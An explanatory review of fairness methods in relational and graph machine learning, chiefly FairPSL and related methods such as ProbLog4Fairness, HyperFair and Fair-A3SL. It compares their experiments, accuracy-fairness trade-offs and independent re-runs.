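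Farnadi and her co-authors don't raise this objection, but later work on other classifiers supports it. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) argues that equal average predictions are necessary but not sufficient for demographic parity, and that the gap can change with the cut-off. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg found that a model can satisfy a relaxed fairness constraint and still be surprisingly unfair.

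A lottery that used each score as a person's chance of acceptance would solve the problem on average, because both groups of ten would expect 4.5 acceptances. This fits the interpretation of PSL values as rounding probabilities, but few conferences or employers would want to decide by lottery. The solver could instead apply the limit directly to yes-or-no decisions, but the optimization problem would then lose the convexity that Theorem 1 guarantees.

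### Equality of opportunity needs the true outcomes

Equality of opportunity would compare acceptance rates only among authors whose papers are good, but the conference doesn't know which papers are good when it makes its predictions. In FairPSL, this comparison would put the unknown atom HighQuality(p) into F2, so Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020) faced the same difficulty in *HyperFair*, which replaces hard limits with weighted penalties. One measure was based on people's true film ratings, so they used averages of the ratings already observed instead.

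In the workshop paper, Farnadi and colleagues proposed dealing with merit during training, when some true outcomes may be available. Training chooses the rule weights W to maximise

log P_W(y | x) − γ · E_W[ |M(y_PG) − M(y_UG)| ].

The first term is higher when the weights make the known outcomes y more probable, given the evidence x. The second term penalises unfairness, based on the expected difference in M between protected and unprotected people. M is a measure such as the share of deserving people who receive a favourable prediction. The constant γ sets how important fairness is.

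For example, suppose a model recommends 6 of 10 qualified women and 9 of 10 qualified men for promotion. The gap is 0.3, and with γ = 10 the penalty is 3. Training could then select weights that closed the gap entirely, as long as they reduced the data's probability by a factor of at most about 20 (e³ ≈ 20).

The method requires "known fair truth values" for some members of both groups, meaning the decisions they should have received. Past promotions can't supply these values if the managers who made them were biased, so a company might have to pay a panel to reassess old cases. The penalty also doesn't guarantee fairness for new employees, because it applies only to the training examples. The workshop paper reports no experiment with this objective, and the two longer papers leave it out.

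### Modelling how the bias arose

A more recent method replaces the fairness limit with a description of how the data became biased. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition of fairness is universally accepted and some are incompatible with each other, so it may be easier to state what went wrong in a particular case.

They write this description in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. ProbLog programs are directed, which suits describing how one thing led to another. PSL's weighted rules, by contrast, are soft constraints between statements and have no causal direction, as Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) explain in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*.

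In the simplest example, an applicant gets a loan if they can repay it and are not affected by bias, which affects 10% of people in a poor neighbourhood. Mary and John can both repay, but only Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood, so her chance of a loan is 0.9 and his is 1.

Training takes three steps:

1. A neural network predicts the fair answer, such as the probability h that an applicant can repay.
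2. The program converts h into the probability of the biased answer in the records. If bias can only turn a yes into a no, with probability q, the result is h(1 − q).
3. Training compares this result with the records and adjusts the network.

If the bank approved 72% of applicants like Mary and q is 0.1, the best fit is h = 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After training, the bank drops the second step and uses h. The program can also describe biased measurements, such as judging job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

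Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known bias. It came close to the accuracy and fairness of a network trained on unbiased data. When the groups also differed for legitimate reasons, it removed only the bias, while the competing fairness methods wrongly forced the gap between groups to zero. A FairPSL limit with a small δ would presumably also force the gap close to zero.

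A second test used records of 856 students whose real exam results were available. Other researchers had prompted annotators to make predictions of these results that were biased against male students. The method learned from the biased predictions and matched the real results better than the competing fairness methods did, though not as well as a network trained on the real results. The competing methods appeared better when scored against the biased predictions, which shows that a fairness test without true outcomes can mislead.

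A third test looked at whether celebrities in photographs had their mouths slightly open. Correcting for three sources of labelling error together worked much better than correcting for one.

The main drawback is that someone must know how often the bias occurs. If the network has to learn the rate and the fair answer together, several solutions can fit the data equally well, some of them biased. Small errors in the rate do little harm. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating one rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 184 people from the disadvantaged group who deserved a favourable answer and whose records show what they received. By the same formula, a margin of 5 points requires about 738.

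An analyst can use FairPSL without these rates, but needs a reason to believe that the groups should do equally well. None of the ProbLog4Fairness experiments includes links between people. The language could express such links, for example with a rule that a manager from another group turns a good opinion into a bad one with some probability, but the analyst would then need an estimate of that probability too.

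## Does it make predictions fairer, and at what cost?

FairPSL closes the gap in average scores between the two groups, in the original tests and in a re-run by other researchers. Its effect on accuracy is much less clear, because accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. All the tests of relational patterns used synthetic data.

### The paper-reviewing test

In the AIES paper, Farnadi and colleagues simulated three conferences with 102, 109 and 101 papers. Each conference had 20 institutes, which submitted about five papers apiece, and each institute had an even chance of being top-ranked. Two reviewers chosen at random from a pool of 30 assessed each paper.

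The bias came from the probability that a good paper by a student would get a positive review. For students from undistinguished and top institutes, respectively, this probability was 0.3 and 0.7 in set 1, 0.6 and 0.6 in set 2, and 0.5 and 0.9 in set 3.

Farnadi and her co-authors ran FairPSL with six values of δ, from 0.5 down to 0.001. At 0.001, all three fairness measures reached their ideal values. This mainly confirms that the software works, since the solver can only return solutions within the limit set by δ. The result applies to the soft scores, not to final yes-or-no decisions.

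They measured accuracy by comparing the scores with each paper's true quality, which the simulation records. They used AUC, the chance that a good paper scores higher than a poor one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the change from ordinary PSL to FairPSL with a risk difference limit of 0.001.

| Set | Protected students | Unprotected students | Non-students | All authors |
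|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 → 0.924 | 0.722 → 0.726 | 0.882 → 0.887 | 0.834 → 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.575 → 0.541 | 0.944 → 0.838 | 0.877 → 0.829 | 0.810 → 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.926 → 0.931 | 0.727 → 0.737 | 0.701 → 0.769 | 0.762 → 0.793 |

Farnadi and colleagues' conclusion that FairPSL "guarantees fairness without hurting accuracy" fits sets 1 and 3, but in set 2 the AUC fell for every group, and by 0.106 for unprotected students. Reviewers in set 2 treated good student papers the same regardless of institute. The limit therefore reduced accuracy most where there was the least bias to correct, perhaps because it erased chance differences in quality between two small groups.

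The overall AUC can change even when each group's AUC barely changes. If the limit raises every score in the protected group by the same amount, the order within that group stays the same, but a good paper from an undistinguished institute may now rank above a poor one from a top institute. This could explain set 1, where the overall AUC rose by 0.053 although no group's AUC changed by more than 0.011. A copying error is also possible, because FairPSL's overall AUC in set 1 is identical to its AUC for non-students.

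The results come from a single draw of the data and have no error bars. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.83 from 100 papers, half of them good, has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. Testing both methods on the same papers makes the comparison more precise than this margin suggests, but changes of 0.03 to 0.05 might still not recur in a new sample.

### The company test

For the 2019 article, Farnadi and colleagues used their synthetic company of 100 randomly labelled people. Regardless of label, 40% of employees were qualified for promotion. Of the qualified employees, 60% performed well, compared with 10% of the others. Employees submitted 60% of their opinions of colleagues.

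There were seven settings. In the unbiased one, every submitted opinion was correct. In three others, employees gave negative opinions of about a third, two thirds or all of their qualified colleagues from the other group. In the remaining three, they gave positive opinions of the same shares of unqualified colleagues from their own group.

The two methods had similar AUCs in all seven settings. FairPSL often did better for the protected group, and it was slightly better overall in the two settings with the most favouritism towards unqualified colleagues. Without bias, the methods performed about equally well. Farnadi and her co-authors show these results in a bar chart without error bars, but report the same behaviour in companies of 50 to 500 people. They conclude, more carefully than in 2018, that FairPSL keeps its accuracy "in these settings at least".

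They also tried companies where one group worked only at the bottom. They report greater discrimination there, without giving figures, and FairPSL behaved as before. Discrimination was probably greater because employees at the bottom had few or no managers from their own group to balance the unfavourable opinions. If a group works only at the lowest level, all of its members have managers from the other group. The relational pattern then protects only that group and the head of the company, so an ordinary attribute test would do almost as well.

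Both simulations favour FairPSL because the groups are equally good by design. Neither tests what happens when the groups really differ.

### An outside re-run

Zhang and Ramesh (2020), in *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures*, compared FairPSL with their own method, Fair-A3SL, which learns the rules instead of relying on an expert to write them. Fair-A3SL uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards:

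1. The program builds a set of rules one atom at a time.
2. It learns a weight for each rule.
3. It makes predictions subject to FairPSL's fairness limits.
4. It receives a reward, which is higher if the rules fit the data and lower if they are long, numerous or unfair.

After many attempts, it keeps the set with the highest reward. The training data contain true outcomes, so the reward can include fairness measures that require them, such as equalized odds, which compares the groups' rates of correct and mistaken acceptances.

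Zhang and Ramesh generated 100 papers with the same two review probabilities as set 3 and repeated the test on five splits of the data. The table gives averages and, for AUC, standard deviations.

| Method | Gap in refusal rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PSL with hand-written rules | 0.2766 | 0.835 ± 0.042 |
| FairPSL with hand-written rules | 0.0005 | 0.789 ± 0.031 |
| Learned rules, no fairness measures | 0.0661 | 0.854 ± 0.036 |
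| Fair-A3SL, limits only | 0.0002 | 0.804 ± 0.049 |
| Fair-A3SL, limits and a weak equalized-odds penalty | 0.0059 | 0.812 ± 0.008 |
| Fair-A3SL, limits and a strong equalized-odds penalty | 0.0001 | 0.740 ± 0.001 |

Only the size of the gap, not its direction, is safe to interpret, because the published ratios imply that the group labelled "protected" had the lower refusal rate.

FairPSL again removed the gap, but the AUC fell by 0.047, whereas in set 3 it had risen by 0.031. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The scoring may also have differed. Farnadi and her co-authors scored predictions against the papers' true quality, while Zhang and Ramesh seem to have scored them against the area chair's summaries. Those summaries depend on the biased reviews, so a prediction that corrected the bias would count as a mistake.

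The limit may also have been stricter than the reported δ of 0.1. When a limit forces a solver to change its answer, the new answer normally lies at the edge of the permitted range, but the gap here is 0.0005, far below 0.1.

The learned rules had less than a quarter of the original gap even without any fairness measure, and they had the highest AUC. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from the hand-written rules, so an analyst should check the rules before adding a limit.

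Zhang and Ramesh also tested Fair-A3SL on real COMPAS records, with groups based on race. Fair-A3SL had a gap of 0.0035 and an AUC of 0.710, while the most accurate competing method had a gap of 0.052 and an AUC of 0.713. They list rules that their method learned from these records without fairness measures but don't report how well those rules performed, so the fairness measures' effect on accuracy is unknown.

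### Film recommendations

The largest test of fairness in PSL by Farnadi's group used real film ratings. *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues, 2018) starts with rules that predict a person's rating of a film from average ratings, similar users and similar films. It then adds soft fairness rules instead of FairPSL's hard limits.

These rules give each film two hidden scores, one for women and one for men. A high rating pushes up the score for the rater's gender. Two more rules pull the two scores closer together. Each genre has a similar pair of scores.

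The test used 443,079 ratings from the MovieLens website, given by 2,965 people to 1,305 films. The error in the table is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The gap is the difference between the average predicted ratings for women and men. Matrix factorization, a standard method, describes each user and film by a short list of numbers learned from past ratings.

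| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings only | 0.997 | 0.144 |
| PSL with similar users and films | 0.922 | 0.224 |
| The same model with fairness rules | 0.908 | 0.159 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.944 | 0.084 |

Linking similar users and films made the predictions more accurate but widened the gap by 0.080. The fairness rules reversed about four fifths of that increase and reduced the error a little further. They may have improved accuracy by using one gender's ratings to help predict the other's, which would be useful for films with few ratings. Matrix factorization had a much smaller gap but was less accurate.

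The fairness rules didn't improve every measure. The gap between the groups in how far the model overestimated their ratings grew from 0.144 to 0.158. A gap of zero is also not obviously the right target for matters of taste. In a smaller MovieLens dataset that Zhang and Ramesh used, women rated musicals 0.73 on average and men 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the film result didn't repeat

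*HyperFair*, from Getoor's group in 2020, replaces these rules with a penalty on a chosen fairness measure. To reduce the gap in average ratings, the model takes the difference between the average predictions for each gender, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the total that the solver minimises.

Dickens and colleagues also re-ran the 2018 fairness rules on almost the same data. The rules reduced neither the gap, which was 0.0274 with them and 0.0270 without them, nor the error, which was 0.932 with them and 0.931 without them. HyperFair's penalty reduced the gap to 0.0215 but raised the error to 0.945.

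One reason is that the new base model, which included predictions from three other recommendation methods, was already much fairer. Its gap was only about an eighth of the 0.224 in the earlier study, so there was little to remove. Dickens and colleagues suggest another reason, that the goals of equal average ratings and equal errors may conflict, which would make it hard for one set of rules to achieve both.

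The printed rules also contain a loophole that neither paper mentions. They push the hidden scores up but never down, so setting every hidden score to 1 satisfies all the fairness rules without changing any predicted rating. The original software probably contained more than these rules, since its predictions changed. A re-run that followed the printed rules exactly would have almost no effect, which is what Dickens and colleagues found.

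The comparison with matrix factorization also changed. Matrix factorization had nearly the same error in both studies (0.944 and 0.945), but its gap was 0.084 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. Adding a fairness penalty to it barely changed the gap in 2018 (0.083) but reduced it to 0.011 in 2020. Farnadi and her co-authors trained the model for 100 rounds, while Dickens and colleagues trained it for 500, so the 2018 study may have underestimated how well matrix factorization can perform.

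Zhang and Ramesh also re-ran the 2018 rules on the smaller dataset. The mean squared error fell from 0.0404 to 0.0346, but the gap rose slightly, from 0.00424 to 0.00465. The improvement in accuracy therefore appeared in one of the two re-runs, and the smaller gap appeared in neither.

HyperFair's result was modest partly because its fairness penalty had a weight of 1, which made it small next to the combined penalties from hundreds of thousands of ratings. In a second experiment, Dickens and colleagues applied the penalty to another model's finished predictions and tried weights of up to 10,000. The gap fell almost to zero, and the error rose only moderately.

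### Evidence from real decisions

The film study used real data, but its groups were simply women and men. No published FairPSL experiment applies a relational pattern to real decisions about people. However, there is good evidence that the bias in the conference example exists.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) compared two sets of reviewers at a conference on web search and data mining. Those who could see the authors' names and institutions were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors or top institutions. The paper acknowledges that this may not be pure prejudice, because an author's record could help a reviewer judge the work.

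*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that began hiding authors' identities from reviewers in 2018. After the change, the most prestigious authors received significantly lower scores. Papers rejected under the old system had more citations than those rejected under the new one, which suggests that anonymous review identified weak papers better.

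*Causal Relational Learning* (2020) comes closest to a relational test on real decisions. It introduces a logical language for asking cause-and-effect questions about linked data and examines, among other questions, how authors' prestige affects their review scores with and without anonymity. On synthetic data, the relational method recovered the true effect, while an analysis that ignored the links did not. The method measures bias but doesn't correct predictions.

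Records like these could show whether FairPSL closes a real gap between institutes. Measuring its accuracy would be harder because nobody knows the true quality of each paper, and citations are an imperfect substitute.

### The cost of fairness on graphs

Newer research on graph neural networks has used much more real data, though it defines groups by attributes. Its results suggest that the loss from making predictions fairer depends heavily on the dataset.

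Sasaki compared eight methods, including one with no fairness measure, on nine graphs. More accurate models were clearly less fair on the three graphs built from knowledge bases such as Wikidata, where the task was to predict people's occupations. On several other graphs, the trade-off was weak or reversed.

Unequal outcomes explain only part of this. In the labelled Wikidata records, about 77% of the men are politicians but only 21% of the women, so a perfectly accurate model would have a risk difference of 0.56 and could close that gap only by making mistakes. But the trade-off was also strong in the YAGO graph, where the two nationality groups have almost equal rates in the occupations to be predicted (47% and 49%). There, a method called FairDrop cut the gap in predictions from 24 to 13 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 70% to 62%.

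Some methods designed to make predictions fairer made them less fair. On Wikidata, FairSIN raised accuracy from 67% to 73% but widened the gap from 2 to 21 percentage points. The rule for when to stop training accounted for nearly half of the variation in the gap on the knowledge graphs.

Two papers from 2026 report smaller losses in performance. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) uses an approach close to FairPSL's. Its network repeatedly makes linked people's internal representations more alike, then adjusts them so that the groups' averages stay within a limit. As in FairPSL, the underlying problem is convex. Compared with the same kind of network without the limit, the gap between groups in final yes-or-no decisions shrank substantially, with a negligible loss in performance. The FairPSL paper did not measure the gap in final decisions. *FairProp* also confirms that equal averages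 are not enough to close this gap, because the spread of values within each group matters too.

In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), the two models with the smallest fairness gaps lost 2% to 3% in accuracy. The uncertainties were too large to establish that these models beat existing methods. One existing method, for example, had a gap of 5.2 percentage points, plus or minus 5.3.

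*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) re-tested MORAL, a method for recommending links. MORAL trains separate models for links between two women, between two men and between a woman and a man. It then builds a ranked list, choosing each link to keep the proportions of the three types close to those in the existing network. Dyadic parity can fail to detect when a list ranks links between women near the bottom, because it counts them together with links between men.

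MORAL matched or beat the competing methods' fairness scores on all six datasets and lost little precision. But it preserves any imbalance already in the network, so it prevents a system from making segregation worse but doesn't reduce it. Oldenburg and colleagues found that the original code calculated the target mix and demographic parity incorrectly. The original study reported a precision of about 0 for a competing method on credit data, but that method scored 1.00 in the re-run.
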